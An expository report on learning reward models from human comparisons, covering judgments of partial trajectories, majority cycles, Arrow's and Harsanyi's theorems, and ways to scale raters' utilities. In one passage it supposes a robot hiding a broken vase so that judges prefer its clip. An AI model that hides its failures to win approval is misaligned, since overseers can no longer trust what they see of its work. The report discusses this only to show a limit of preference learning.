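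An action's advantage is how much the expected total reward improves if the agent takes that action and then follows a given policy, compared with following the policy from the start. Marklund and Van Roy (2024) prove in *Choice Between Partial Trajectories* that replacing the rewards with these advantages lowers every policy's value from a given state by the same amount. The replacement amounts to shaping, averaged over the possible next states, where each state's potential is the given policy's expected total from that state. This works only if the advantages are calculated from the environment's true transition probabilities.

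### Judging part of a history

Complete histories can be very long, so designers usually ask people to compare short clips instead. A person's answer may then depend on what they expect to happen after each clip ends. For example, someone comparing two first replies from an assistant may prefer the one that asks for the patient's weight to the one that recommends a dose immediately, because they expect the question to lead to a better dose.

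Marklund and Van Roy give the example of a robot looking for treasure on a grid. To add some numbers, suppose the robot starts one cell from the left edge and four cells from the treasure, which is at the right edge. Each step subtracts 1 point, and reaching the treasure adds 10. In clip A, the robot moves one cell left. In clip B, it moves two cells right. The rewards within the clips are −1 for A and −2 for B, so a judge who counted only those would choose A.

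A judge who also thinks about what comes next would choose B, because the robot has five steps left after A and only two after B. But if the judge mistakenly believes that the robot can leave through the left edge and reappear on the right, they expect just one more step after A:

| | Clip A | Clip B |
|---|---|---|
| Reward within the clip | −1 | −2 |
| Total with a correct belief | −1 + 5 = 4 | −2 + 8 = 6 |
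| Total with the mistaken belief | −1 + 9 = 8 | −2 + 8 = 6 |

Both judges want the robot to reach the treasure quickly, and they choose different clips only because they disagree about the grid.

Designers often assume that a judge compares clips by their partial return, the sum of the rewards within each clip. A reward model trained on this assumption can reward a sign of future success as if it were the goal. For example, a judge who only wants to win at chess may choose clips in which the opponent loses a queen, and the model may learn to reward capturing queens. This distortion can occur even if the judge's expectations are correct. Marklund and Van Roy describe two actions with rewards of 0 and 0.5. If the judge expects to gain 1 more point after the first and lose 1 after the second, the totals are 1 and −0.5, so the judge prefers the first. With enough such comparisons, a model that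 ignores the expected future learns a higher reward for the first action, even though its actual reward is lower.

Alternatively, we can assume that the judge adds up the advantages of the actions in each clip. This accounts for the judge's expectations but requires them to be correct. In the treasure example, the mistaken judge thinks moving left from the left edge is the best move, so that move has an advantage of 0, while moving right has an advantage of −2. A robot that uses these advantages as rewards will push against the wall forever, receiving 0 each time. The advantage is calculated using the state the judge expects to follow, but the robot stays in the same place. A true shaping term would use the state that actually follows.

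Marklund and Van Roy recommend the bootstrapped return, which adds an estimate V of the future reward to the rewards within the clip:

r(s₀, a₀) + … + r(s_{T−1}, a_{T−1}) + V(s_T)

The reward model learns r and V together from the comparisons, so V can account for the judge's expectations. The Alignment Theorem gives conditions under which this separates goals from beliefs. First, some Markov reward must represent the judge's preferences over lotteries of infinite histories. Second, the judge must compare clips by imagining how each would continue, using a single policy and a single model of the environment whose long-run behaviour doesn't depend on the starting state. The judge's model can be wrong. Under these conditions, some pair of r and V reproduces the judge's comparisons of clips, and in any such pair, r represents the judge's preferences over the lotteries.

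The theorem needs neither noisy choices nor explicit lotteries because, as Marklund and Van Roy explain, the proportion of time a long history spends in each state can play the role of a probability. Suppose the best kind of step has a reward of 1 and the worst a reward of 0. If a judge is indifferent between a long history with nine best steps for every worst step and an equally long history of middling steps, a middling step has a reward of 0.9. This assumes that rewards add up and that the two histories end in equally promising states. Real judges might struggle to compare histories that are long enough to make this precise.

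Shorter clips can be enough if choices are noisy and follow the Bradley–Terry model. Marklund and Van Roy simulated two people who wanted a robot to reach the same corner of a five-by-five grid, one of whom believed the robot could pass through the walls and come out on the other side. From about 15,000 comparisons of short clips, the algorithm recovered the reward the two people shared with a typical error of 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1. The simulated people chose exactly as the algorithm assumed, so the experiment doesn't show that real people choose this way.

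Larger expected future rewards slowed learning considerably because they had more influence on the choices. Comparing clips that ended in the same state sped up learning, because both clips then had the same expected future rewards, which cancelled out.

The bootstrapped model also works if judges use the partial return, because it can set V to 0 everywhere. But if judges compare advantages based on false beliefs, none of the three models reliably recovers their goals. Marklund and Van Roy also assume that judges can observe the states their reward depends on. If a robot hides a broken vase before the clip ends, a judge who sees only a clean floor may prefer that clip to one in which the vase stays intact but some dust remains.

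## Majority cycles and Arrow's theorem

So far, this report has mostly covered the preferences of one person. Reward models usually learn from many people, who disagree. If we combine their judgments by letting the majority decide each comparison, the results may not form a ranking, even when each person's judgments do.

### Condorcet's example

The Marquis de Condorcet described majority cycles in 1785. Suppose three raters rank three drafts of a wedding speech: a funny one (A), a moving one (B) and a short one (C).

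| | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rater 1 | A | B | C |
| Rater 2 | B | C | A |
| Rater 3 | C | A | B |

Raters 1 and 3 prefer A to B, raters 1 and 2 prefer B to C, and raters 2 and 3 prefer C to A. So A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each by two votes to one. This is a majority cycle, also called a Condorcet cycle.

No numbers can represent these judgments, just as none can represent one person's cyclic preferences, so the group has no ordinal utility, let alone a cardinal one. Measuring each rater's utilities more precisely would not change any of the votes.

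The cycle also lets whoever sets the order of voting choose the winner. If the raters vote on A against B first and then on the winner against C, they end up with C. If they start with B against C, they end up with A, and if they start with C against A, they end up with B.

*Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences* (Liu, Long and colleagues, 2025) proves that, if there are no ties, some reward scores the majority's choice higher in every comparison exactly when there is no majority cycle. We can construct this reward by starting with any response and repeatedly moving to one that beats it. Without a cycle, this search never returns to an earlier response, so it eventually reaches one that beats all the others. That response gets the highest reward, and the same search among the remaining responses finds the next highest, and so on.

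It is enough to look for cycles of three. Suppose A beats B, B beats C, C beats D and D beats A. If C beats A, then A, B and C form a cycle. If A beats C, then A, C and D form one. The same argument works for longer cycles.

Condorcet's example is as strong as a cycle of three can be when every rater has a consistent ranking. Each ranking can agree with at most two of "A over B", "B over C" and "C over A", so the three vote shares add up to at most 2, and the smallest cannot exceed two thirds.

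### Arrow's theorem

We might hope that some method other than majority voting would always turn individual rankings into a sensible group ranking. In 1950 the economist Kenneth Arrow proved that none does, if "sensible" means meeting five conditions, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arrow's Theorem* sets out:

- Unrestricted domain: the method works for every combination of individual rankings.
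- Social ordering: the result is always a ranking, never a cycle.
- Weak Pareto: if everyone prefers A to B, so does the group.
- Independence of irrelevant alternatives: the group's comparison of A and B depends only on how each person compares A and B.
- Non-dictatorship: there is no one person whose strict preferences the group always follows.

With at least three options and a finite group of at least two people, no method meets all five.

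One way to prove this is to show that the other four conditions create a dictator. Call a set of people decisive if the group prefers one option to another whenever everyone in the set does. The Pareto condition makes the set of all people decisive. Now take any decisive set with at least two members, divide it into two parts, S and T, and give people the rankings from Condorcet's example:

| | Ranking |
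|---|---|
| Everyone in S | A ≻ B ≻ C |
| Everyone in T | B ≻ C ≻ A |
| Everyone else | C ≻ A ≻ B |

Everyone in S and T prefers B to C, so the group does too. If the group also prefers A to C, S has prevailed against everybody else, since only S has that preference. If it doesn't, the group ranks C at least as high as A, so by transitivity it prefers B to A, and T has prevailed against everybody else.

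A set that can prevail like this on one pair can prevail on every pair. Suppose S prevails on A over C. Let everyone in S rank A ≻ C ≻ B, and let everyone else put C first and rank A and B however they like. The group prefers A to C because S does, and C to B because everyone does, so it prefers A to B. By independence, C's position cannot affect how the group compares A and B, so the group must prefer A to B whenever everyone in S does, whatever the others think. Similar steps cover the remaining pairs, so S is decisive. The same reasoning applies to T if T prevailed instead. Either way, we have a smaller decisive set, and we can keep dividing it until it contains one person.

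The theorem implies that any method will violate one of the conditions for some combination of rankings, so a designer has to choose which condition to give up. Majority voting violates social ordering because some groups' preferences, though not all, form a cycle. A reward model always produces a ranking, so it must violate a different condition. Halpern and colleagues explain that an unrestricted Bradley–Terry reward ranks responses by Borda score, the probability of being preferred to a randomly drawn rival. This violates independence, because the order of two responses can depend on which other responses they are compared with.

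Gordienko, Jansen and colleagues (2026) give an example of such a violation in *Beyond Arrow*. They ranked 15 language models on a history test by averaging each model's ranks for accuracy, speed and brevity. Claude 3 Opus came third and GPT-3.5 fifth. They then added Llama 2, which was less accurate than all 15 but faster than Claude 3 Opus and slower than GPT-3.5. This pushed Claude 3 Opus down a place on speed, and GPT-3.5 overtook it in the overall ranking, although neither model's results had changed. Adding a model reversed the order of at least one pair of models in 44 of the 57 subjects they examined.

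Arrow's conditions also require a complete ranking, but a designer may need only the best option. In an example by Liu and colleagues, response A beats B with 51% of the vote, B beats C with 51%, and C beats A with 54%. A fourth response, D, beats A, B and C with 53%, 52% and 51%. D is a Condorcet winner, meaning it beats every other option in a head-to-head vote, even though A, B and C form a cycle.

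### Single-peaked preferences

Giving up the unrestricted domain is reasonable if people's rankings have a common structure. In 1948 the economist Duncan Black identified one such structure, single-peaked preferences, that prevents majority cycles. Preferences are single-peaked if the options can be placed on a line so that each person has a favourite and likes options less the further they are from it on either side. Answer length is a natural example. Some raters want a short answer and others a long one, but a rater who wants a short answer prefers a medium one to a long one.

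This prevents cycles because, of any three options on the line, nobody ranks the middle one last. Anyone who prefers left to middle must therefore prefer middle to right, and so left to right. If a majority prefers left to middle, that same majority prefers left to right, so there can be no cycle in which left beats middle, middle beats right and right beats left. The same argument with left and right swapped rules out the opposite cycle. With an odd number of raters there are no ties, so the majority judgments form a complete ranking. Its top option is the favourite of the median rater, the one whose peak is in the middle when the raters' peaks are in order.

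As Morreau (2014) points out in *Notes to Arrow's Theorem*, no arrangement of the options makes Condorcet's example single-peaked. Each of A, B and C comes last for one rater, so whichever option we put in the middle, some rater ranks it last.

Responses that differ in more than one way often can't be ordered along a single line. Raters might agree on which answers are longer and which are more cautious, but weigh length and caution differently. Majorities can still form a ranking when preferences aren't single-peaked. Gordienko and colleagues tested for single-peakedness and two other conditions that prevent cycles, treating performance measures as voters and machine-learning methods as options. Of the 80 datasets in their OpenML collection, only four met any of the conditions, but 40 produced a complete majority ranking.

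### The loop test for a Bradley–Terry reward

The absence of cycles only ensures that a reward can match the direction of each majority. A Bradley–Terry reward also has to match its size, because the gap between two rewards must equal the log-odds of the choice, ln(p / (1 − p)). Going around any loop of comparisons, the gaps must cancel:

(r(A) − r(B)) + (r(B) − r(C)) + (r(C) − r(A)) = 0

The log-odds around every loop must add up to zero. In *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning*, Dong, Yu and Poupart (2026) apply this test to a cycle of three responses, each of which beats the next two thirds of the time. The odds in each comparison are 2 to 1, so the sum is 3 ln 2, or about 2.08. Changing the link function would not help, because every term in a majority cycle would still be positive and the sum could not be zero.

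Preferences can also fail the test without forming a cycle. If people choose A over B two thirds of the time and B over C two thirds of the time, the odds multiply to 4 to 1, so they must choose A over C 80% of the time to pass. If they choose A over C only two thirds of the time, the reward can still put the responses in the right order, but it can't match all three frequencies.

Combining raters' choices can produce data that no Bradley–Terry reward fits exactly, even when no two raters have opposite preferences. Suppose one rater follows the Bradley–Terry model with utilities of 4, 2 and 0 for A, B and C, and another is indifferent and chooses at random. Together they choose A over B 69% of the time, B over C 69% and A over C 74%. Under a Bradley–Terry reward, the log-odds of A over C would equal the sum of the log-odds of A over B and B over C, but here that sum is 0.80 + 0.80 = 1.60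 and the log-odds of A over C are only 1.05.

With real data the sum will rarely be exactly zero, so we need to compare it with its standard error. With 100 independent comparisons of each pair, the standard error is a little under 0.4 in both examples. A sum of 2.08 is therefore clear evidence against a Bradley–Terry reward, while 0.55 could easily be due to chance.

### Separating the utility from the cycle

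The loop test shows whether a utility fits, but not how much of the data it explains. Jiang, Lim and colleagues (2008), in *Statistical ranking and combinatorial Hodge theory*, measure this with the Hodge decomposition, a technique from geometry. Think of each comparison as an arrow between two options, with a number for the strength of the preference, such as the log-odds. The decomposition splits every number into two parts:

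- The utility part is the difference between the two options' utilities. It adds up to zero around every loop.
- The circulating part is like water flowing around a closed system of pipes, where as much flows into each option as flows out of it.

This split is unique. The utilities are those that fit the data with the smallest total squared error, and they are unique up to an added constant if chains of comparisons link all the options. If people have compared every pair equally often, we can calculate an option's utility by adding up its log-odds against all the others and dividing by the number of options.

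In Condorcet's example, A has log-odds of 0.69 against B and −0.69 against C, which add up to zero. The same is true of B and C. All three utilities are therefore zero, and the whole of the data circulates. The table compares this with a case that has both parts:

| | Log-odds | Utility part | Circulating part |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Condorcet's example** | | | |
| A over B | 0.69 | 0 | 0.69 |
| B over C | 0.69 | 0 | 0.69 |
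| C over A | 0.69 | 0 | 0.69 |
| **Mixed example** | | | |
| A over B | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| B over C | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| C over A | −1 | −2 | 1 |

In the mixed example, A has a utility of 1, B of 0 and C of −1. The squares of the log-odds add up to 9, with 6 from the utility part and 3 from the circulating part, so the utilities explain two thirds of the data by this measure. A beats both B and C, and B beats C, so there is no majority cycle. But A beats C only 73% of the time, while a Bradley–Terry reward would require 98% because the other two log-odds are both 2.

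Jiang and colleagues use the size of the circulating part to check how far to trust the ranking. This size depends on how we turn choices into numbers. If we use the winner's margin of victory instead of the log-odds, the circulating part of the mixed example falls from 33% to 27%.

The circulating part also shows where the inconsistency lies. Jiang and colleagues imagine food lovers whose judgments form one cycle among hamburgers, hot dogs and pizza, and another among caviar, foie gras and truffles. Nearly all of them still prefer anything in the second group to anything in the first, so a ranking of the two groups is reliable even though a ranking within each group is not. If people have compared every pair, all inconsistency shows up in loops of three. If some comparisons are missing, it may appear only in longer loops. For example, if people have compared only A with B, B with C, C with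 D and D with A, there is no loop of three to check, but the loop of four may still be inconsistent.

Jiang and colleagues point out that the decomposition needs only a least-squares regression, so it is practical for large sets of options. Finding the ranking that contradicts the fewest pairwise judgments is a much harder computational problem.

### How likely cycles are in theory

The classical calculation assumes that each rater is equally likely to have any ranking, which is known as impartial culture. With three raters and three options, there are 6 × 6 × 6 = 216 combinations of rankings. A cycle requires the raters to hold the three rankings in Condorcet's example, in any order, or the three reversed rankings. That gives 12 combinations, so the probability is 1 in 18, or 5.6%. As the number of raters grows, the probability rises to about 8.8%, which Georges-Théodule Guilbaud calculated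 in 1952. Liu and colleagues instead treated every division of the population among the six rankings as equally likely and found cycles in about 6% of cases.

With more options, cycles become almost certain. For n responses and a fixed number of labelers, at least three, Liu and colleagues prove that the probability of at least one cycle is at least

1 − c₁e^(−c₂n)

where c₁ and c₂ are positive constants. Dong and colleagues describe this as a result about a growing pool of annotators, but the number that has to grow is the number of responses.

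Suppose three labelers rank 300 responses at random, and we divide the responses into 100 separate sets of three. Each set has a 1 in 18 chance of forming a majority cycle, independently of the rest, so the chance that none of them does is (17/18)¹⁰⁰, or about 0.3%. The chance of having no cycles at all is even lower, because other sets of three can also form them.

Liu and colleagues extend the theorem to the Luce model, in which each response has a positive weight and responses with larger weights tend to rank higher. A labeler fills in a ranking from the top, drawing each response from those that remain with probability proportional to its weight. The theorem requires the weights to stay between two fixed positive limits however many responses there are, so no response can be overwhelmingly better than the rest.

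Liu and colleagues' conclusion that rewards cannot accurately capture human preferences is broader than the Luce model supports. In that model, a labeler ranks a response with weight v above one with weight w with probability v / (v + w). This is the Bradley–Terry formula, with the logarithm of the weight as the reward, so a reward fits the whole population's preferences perfectly. The cycles arise only because a small panel does not represent the population exactly. If the number of responses stays fixed and their weights differ, adding labelers makes the cycles disappear.

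Cycles persist in a large population only if people disagree more systematically, as when a third of them hold each ranking in Condorcet's example. Liu and colleagues also acknowledge that labelers usually rank only a few responses.

### Observed cycles

Cycles occur in real votes. Liu and colleagues cite one that Peter Kurrild-Klitgaard reported in 2001, from a poll of Danish voters about who should be prime minister. A 2014 review by Adrian Van Deemen counted 25 cycles in 265 elections, or about 9%. This rate may be too high, because researchers are more likely to write about an election that contains a cycle.

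Preference datasets for language models can rarely reveal majority cycles, because they typically contain only one comparison of any two responses. Dong and colleagues instead used public data on jokes and sushi, which many people had rated or ranked. They described the items with embeddings, lists of numbers that represent their features, and fitted a Bradley–Terry reward to the pooled preferences. As the embeddings became more detailed, the share of the error from inconsistent comparisons increased. Coarse embeddings can hide a cycle by treating two of its items as the same. Comparisons can also fail the loop test without forming a cycle, so this error doesn't show how often cycles occurred.

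Gordienko and colleagues counted cycles directly in results from the 57 subjects of the MMLU test, but their voters were performance metrics. In formal logic, GPT-4 was the most accurate of three models, followed by Qwen1.5 and then GPT-3.5. Qwen1.5 was the fastest, followed by GPT-3.5 and then GPT-4. GPT-3.5 gave the shortest answers, followed by GPT-4 and then Qwen1.5. With one vote for each metric, these rankings match Condorcet's example.

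They found a cycle in 51 of the 57 subjects, which sounds as if cycles are everywhere. But they counted a subject if any three of six metrics produced a cycle among any three models. With 22 models, that allows about 30,000 combinations per subject, so finding at least one cycle is not surprising. Their tests of particular sets of models and metrics give a better idea of the frequency. The table shows how often three metrics failed to produce a transitive majority ranking:

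| Number of models | MMLU results | Random rankings |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1.7% | 5.6% |
| 5 | 6.0% | 32.4% |
| 9 | 20.0% | 85.8% |

So failures were much less common than impartial culture predicts, though they still increased with the number of options. Three accuracy metrics almost always produced a transitive ranking, while one accuracy metric combined with two efficiency metrics failed to do so 19% of the time. If human raters behave similarly, cycles should be rare when they apply the same standard and more common when each cares about something different. But these figures come from metrics, so they don't measure how often human raters form cycles.

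### Cycles within one person

Jiang and colleagues note that a single person who uses several criteria can face the same problem. Someone who compares the three models in pairs and chooses the one that is better on at least two of accuracy, speed and brevity will prefer GPT-4 to Qwen1.5, Qwen1.5 to GPT-3.5, and GPT-3.5 to GPT-4.

In 1969 the psychologist Amos Tversky reported that some people's choices do form cycles. He offered students five gambles, ranging from a 7 in 24 chance of $5 to an 11 in 24 chance of $4. Each step along the range lowered the prize by 25 cents and raised the chance of winning by 1 in 24. Between neighboring gambles, some students usually chose the larger prize because the probabilities looked almost the same, but between the two ends of the range they usually chose the better chance of winning.

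Later researchers questioned whether this shows that the students had intransitive preferences. Tversky had selected eight of 18 students because they seemed prone to the pattern, and he took a student to prefer whichever gamble they chose more than half the time. In 1985 Geoffrey Iverson and Jean-Claude Falmagne reanalysed the data with a stricter statistical test and found a significant violation of transitivity for only one of the eight.

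Even a genuine cycle in someone's choice frequencies can come from transitive preferences that change over time. If a person holds each ranking in Condorcet's example a third of the time, they will choose A over B, B over C and C over A two thirds of the time each. Any ranking agrees with at most two of these choices, so the three frequencies can't add up to more than 2, however the person changes between rankings. In 2011 Michel Regenwetter, Jason Dana and Clintin Davis-Stober tested limits of this kind and found that nearly all the choices they examined were consistent with transitive preferences that vary.

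Testing this requires people to make the same choice many times. Osborne and Rubinstein's questionnaire about holiday packages asked about most pairs only once, so it cannot distinguish people with cyclic preferences from people who made a mistake or changed their minds partway through.

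## Adding utilities across people

A group whose majority judgments form a cycle can still rank its options by adding up people's utilities. Each option then has one total, so if A's total is higher than B's and B's is higher than C's, A's is higher than C's.

Take the three raters whose rankings of the wedding speeches form Condorcet's cycle, and suppose their choices between lotteries give these utilities:

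| | A (funny) | B (moving) | C (short) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rater 1 | 1 | 0.9 | 0 |
| Rater 2 | 0 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Rater 3 | 0.5 | 0 | 1 |
| Total | 1.5 | 1.9 | 1.5 |
| Total with rater 3's scale tripled | 2.5 | 1.9 | 3.5 |

B wins at first because rater 1 likes it almost as much as A. Multiplying rater 3's utilities by three, as in the last row, makes C win without changing any of that rater's preferences, even over lotteries. If we multiply rater 1's utilities by six instead, A wins with 6.5 to B's 6.4. The majority cycle is the same in all three cases.

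Changing a rater's zero doesn't change the order of the totals. For example, adding 10 to all of rater 3's utilities adds 10 to every total. Raters' utilities therefore need a common unit to be summed, but not a common zero. *Interpersonal Utility Comparisons* (Harsanyi, 2008) describes this as the difference between comparing people's gains and comparing how well off they are. Deciding which friend would most enjoy a spare ticket to a Mozart concert requires comparing gains, while the philosopher John Rawls's principle of helping the worst-off group requires knowing who is worst off.

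### Harsanyi's aggregation theorem

Adding is only one way to combine utilities. We could also multiply them, or rank options by the lowest utility anyone gets. In 1955 Harsanyi proved that three conditions leave only addition:

- Each person's preferences over lotteries satisfy the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms.
- The group's preferences over the same lotteries satisfy them too.
- If everyone is indifferent between two lotteries, so is the group. This is called Pareto indifference.

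The group's utility must then be a weighted sum of the individual utilities, plus a constant:

U = a₁u₁ + a₂u₂ + … + aₙuₙ + b

Gustafsson and Kowalczyk (2025), in *Harsanyi’s Utilitarian Theorems without Tears*, give a proof that needs little more than two coin flips. Suppose Ann and Bob each ask the assistant about a medicine, and each has a utility of 1 for the right dose and 0 for a wrong one. Set the group's utility at 0 if both get a wrong dose and 1 if both get the right one. Now let x be any answer to Ann and y any answer to Bob, and compare two flips:

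| | Heads | Tails |
|---|---|---|
| First flip | Ann gets x, Bob gets y | Both get a wrong dose |
| Second flip | Ann gets x, Bob gets a wrong dose | Ann gets a wrong dose, Bob gets y |

Ann has an even chance of x or a wrong dose in both flips, so she is indifferent between them. Bob is indifferent for the same reason, so the group must be too. Its expected utilities for the two flips are therefore equal, and doubling both sides gives

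U(x, y) = U(x, wrong) + U(wrong, y)

To find U(x, wrong), we can replace x with a gamble that Ann finds equally good, which gives her the right dose with probability u(x) and a wrong dose otherwise. Bob gets a wrong dose either way, so he is indifferent too, and the group is again indifferent. So U(x, wrong) equals u(x) × w, where w is the group's utility when Ann gets the right dose and Bob gets a wrong one. The same step for Bob gives him a weight, v, and the group's utility is w times Ann's utility plus v times Bob's.

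The number w measures how good the group thinks it is for Ann alone to get the right dose. The theorem takes that judgment as given, so the proof does not determine w.

Pareto indifference allows zero or negative weights. For example, a group utility of u₁ − u₂ satisfies it, although it counts every gain to the second person as a loss. Harsanyi (1955) noted in *Cardinal Welfare, Individualistic Ethics, and Interpersonal Comparisons of Utility* that ruling out negative weights requires a further postulate. Pivato lists the options in *Weymark's Statement of Harsanyi's Social Aggregation Theorem*. If the group must find one lottery at least as good as another whenever everyone does, no weight is negative. If it must also strictly prefer a lottery that is better for someone and worse for nobody, every weight is positive.

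The coin-flip proof assumes that any answer to Ann can go with any answer to Bob. This fails when everyone hears the same speech, but the theorem still holds. Each lottery over the speeches gives each of the three raters an expected utility. If two lotteries give the same three numbers, every rater is indifferent between them, so the group must be too, and its utility can depend only on those numbers. Mixing two lotteries averages both the three numbers and the group's utility, and only a weighted sum plus a constant preserves averages.

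For the speeches, however, the theorem doesn't rule out any group utility. With weights of 15, 11 and 19, every draft has a weighted total of 24.5, so no lottery over the drafts can be better for one rater without being worse for another. The unanimity conditions therefore never rank one lottery above another, and any group utility over the three drafts corresponds to some set of positive weights.

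### Where the weights could come from

Making all the weights equal for fairness means nothing until each rater's utility scale is fixed, because tripling rater 3's utilities and dividing that rater's weight by three leaves every total unchanged. Greaves defends Harsanyi on other points but accepts that his theorem supports at most a weighted form of utilitarianism.

In *Harsanyi's Aggregation Theorem*, Mongin (1994) proves a version of the theorem for a rule that produces a group ranking from every possible set of individual utility functions. If the rule also satisfies independence of irrelevant alternatives, the weights must be the same for every set. If it also satisfies anonymity, meaning that swapping two people's utility functions never changes the group's ranking, everyone must have the same weight.

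This version avoids weights that depend on the particular people, but it still needs a common unit. The rule treats utilities of (1, 0.9, 0) and (3, 2.7, 0) as different inputs, although they describe the same preferences. Mongin shows that, given his other conditions, requiring the group's ranking to satisfy the independence axiom for lotteries is equivalent to letting that ranking depend on comparisons of units between people.

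Harsanyi also had a more direct argument for equal weights. An impartial observer who has an equal chance of being any of the three raters, with that rater's tastes, has expected utility ⅓u₁ + ⅓u₂ + ⅓u₃. According to *Harsanyi’s simple “proof” of utilitarianism*, a forum post, he thought equal weights followed from such impersonal preferences without any further ethical assumption. But the observer has to compare being rater 1 and hearing A with being rater 3 and hearing C, which already requires comparing the two raters' utilities.

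Philosophers disagree about whether the aggregation theorem involves such comparisons. Broome argued that it presupposes them, while Jeffrey thought we could derive them from a fair group ranking. Gustafsson and Kowalczyk agree with Jacob Nebel that the theorem neither presupposes nor implies them. On their account, the weights convert each person's utility into a moral utility, and only moral utilities are added.

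### Sen's extension of Arrow's theorem

Arrow's theorem starts from rankings, but in 1970 Sen proved that its conclusion also holds for cardinal utilities if there is no way to compare them between people. If the group's ranking must stay the same whenever we change the zero and unit of any person's utility, separately from everyone else's, then Arrow's other conditions again imply a dictator.

Under independence of irrelevant alternatives, the group can compare A and B using only people's utilities for A and B. Suppose rater 1's utilities for them are 1 and 0.9. Subtracting 0.9 and multiplying by ten turns these into 1 and 0, which represent the same preferences equally well. The gap between A and B is therefore small only relative to another gap, such as the one from C up to B, but the group cannot use utilities for C under independence. It can use only the fact that rater 1 prefers A,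 which is the same information used in Arrow's theorem.

Mongin proves that the impossibility remains when the options include lotteries and everyone satisfies the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms. He also shows that a common unit of utility removes it. Summing comparable utilities gives a transitive ranking that respects unanimity, has no dictator, and orders A and B independently of C.

Arrow did not think there was a common unit for different people's utilities. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Choice Theory* quotes his view "that interpersonal comparison of utilities has no meaning". Sen replied that a planner deciding which policy is best for people may need to compare their utilities, even if someone counting votes does not.

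### Comparing one person's gains with another's

Harsanyi thought that economists had exaggerated the difficulty of comparing utilities across people. He argued that people have different utility functions because of their genes, education and experience. If we knew the psychological laws involved, we could write a single function V that takes a person's situation and these characteristics and returns that person's utility. We know V only roughly, so we will make mistakes, especially about people from other cultures, but a judgment can be mistaken and still be meaningful. He conceded that some cases may be impossible to settle, such as whether admirers of a very obscure kind of abstract art enjoy it as much as they claim.

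In his 1955 paper he also argued that if two people show no observable difference, we have no reason to suppose that one gets more satisfaction than the other from the same thing. On this view, equal capacity for satisfaction is the default, and anyone who departs from it needs evidence.

Ng, in *Welfare Economics and Interpersonal Utility Comparisons*, proposes a unit based on Edgeworth's idea of the smallest increase in happiness that a person can perceive. If the same improvement takes Ann through ten perceptible steps and Bob through five, it is worth twice as much to Ann. Gustafsson and Kowalczyk point out that, on this measure, a person who notices finer differences gains more from the same rise in income. It is not obvious that sensitivity to small changes should count for so much.

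### Four ways to set the scales

A designer with thousands of raters cannot study each one's psychology, but could set the scales by a rule. Here are four such rules:

- **Common range.** Each rater's worst option gets 0 and the best gets 1.
- **Equal variance.** Each rater's utilities are divided by their standard deviation across the options.
- **Money.** Each option gets the price a rater would pay to have it instead of the worst one.
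- **Equal budgets.** Each rater divides 100 points among the options, in proportion to how far each is above the worst.

The next table applies them to the speeches, assuming that every rater would pay $100 to replace the worst draft with the best. B wins under all four if everyone is honest. Rater 3 likes B least, and can change the result under every rule by giving a false report:

| Scale | Honest totals (A, B, C) | Rater 3's false report (A, B, C) | New totals (A, B, C) |
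|---|---|---|---|
| Common range | 1.5, 1.9, 1.5 | 0.95, 0, 1 | 1.95, 1.9, 1.5 |
| Equal variance | 3.45, 4.45, 3.67 | 1, 0, 0.8 | 4.54, 4.45, 3.08 |
| Money | $150, $190, $150 | $150, $0, $300 | $250, $190, $350 |
| Equal budgets | 86, 114, 100 | 0, 0, 100 | 53, 114, 133 |

If utilities are scaled to a common range, rater 3 can change the winner just by exaggerating how good A is, without changing the order of the drafts. Scaling to equal variance makes this harder. Raising A increases the spread of rater 3's utilities, so dividing by the standard deviation shrinks them all, and rater 3 can change the winner only by claiming to prefer A to C.

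Scaling utilities to a common range and scaling them to equal variance also favour different people. Suppose one rater loves one of ten drafts, another loves five, and each finds the rest equally bad. A common range puts the gap between good and bad at 1 for both raters. Equal variance puts it at 3.3 for the first and 2 for the second, so it gives more weight to a rater who strongly prefers one option to all the others. *Statistical normalization methods in interpersonal and intertheoretic comparisons* defends equal variance as the most plausible way to give everyone an equal say. Whitfill and Slocum applied this rule by dividing each labeller's prices by their standard deviation.

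An equal say is not always desirable, though. A common range, equal variance and equal budgets all give someone who barely cares which speech they hear as much influence as someone who cares a great deal. They also make the result depend on which options are on the list. Suppose someone adds an insulting draft, D, which raters 1 and 3 find as bad as their previous worst. Rater 2 finds it far worse than anything else, at −3 on the old scale. Fitting rater 2's utilities between 0 and 1 again compresses those for A, B and C to 0.75, 1 and 0.875, so rater 2 loses most of their influence over the choice among the three. The totals for A, B and C become 2.25, 1.9 and 1.875, and A now wins, although nobody has changed their mind about any of them.

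Sen's theorem explains why no rule that sets the scale from a person's own utilities avoids the problem. Such a rule gives the same result whatever unit the person started with, so it cannot meet all of Arrow's other conditions. *Intertheoretic utility comparison*, another forum post, says that any such scaling that respects unanimity and has no dictator must violate independence of irrelevant alternatives, and that no such scaling is immune to lying.

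Equal budgets penalise people who like several options. Rater 1 has to split the points almost evenly between A and B, while raters 2 and 3 can each give two thirds of theirs to one draft. A rater can gain influence by putting everything on one draft with a chance of winning, as rater 3 does in the table. If all three raters put everything on their favourite, each draft gets 100 points and the reports show only first choices.

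Money is the only one of the four that gives less influence to people who hardly care, but it also gives more to the rich. Rater 3 might honestly offer $300 just because they have more to spend, and C would then win. An old argument for progressive taxation is that a dollar is worth less to a rich person than to a poor one, which suggests scaling down the prices rich people offer. *Toward a Reconstruction of Utility and Welfare Economics* recounts Lionel Robbins's objection that this argument already compares utilities between people. A designer who corrects prices for wealth therefore needs the comparison that money was meant to supply.

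Raters can inflate their stated prices without penalty, but real payments can remove the incentive to do so. In the early 1970s, Edward Clarke and Theodore Groves designed schemes in which each person pays the amount by which their report lowers everyone else's total value. Suppose raters 1 and 2 together value B at $190 and C at $50. If rater 3's report makes C win instead of B, rater 3 pays $140. A rater who values that change at only $100 would lose $40 by exaggerating, while one who values it at $300 would still gain $160 after paying. The scheme gives raters a reason to state their prices truthfully, but it does not make those prices fair.

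### Diamond's objection

Even with agreed scales, adding utilities may leave out fairness. In 1967 the economist Peter Diamond raised this objection to Harsanyi's second condition, that the group's preferences satisfy the expected-utility axioms. Suppose two patients need the same kidney equally. Each has a utility of 1 for getting it and 0 otherwise, so the total is 1 whoever gets it. Flipping a coin also has an expected total of 1. The independence axiom also requires the coin flip to be exactly as good as giving the kidney to either patient, because it is a mixture of two equally good options. But many people think the coin flip is better, since it gives both patients a chance.

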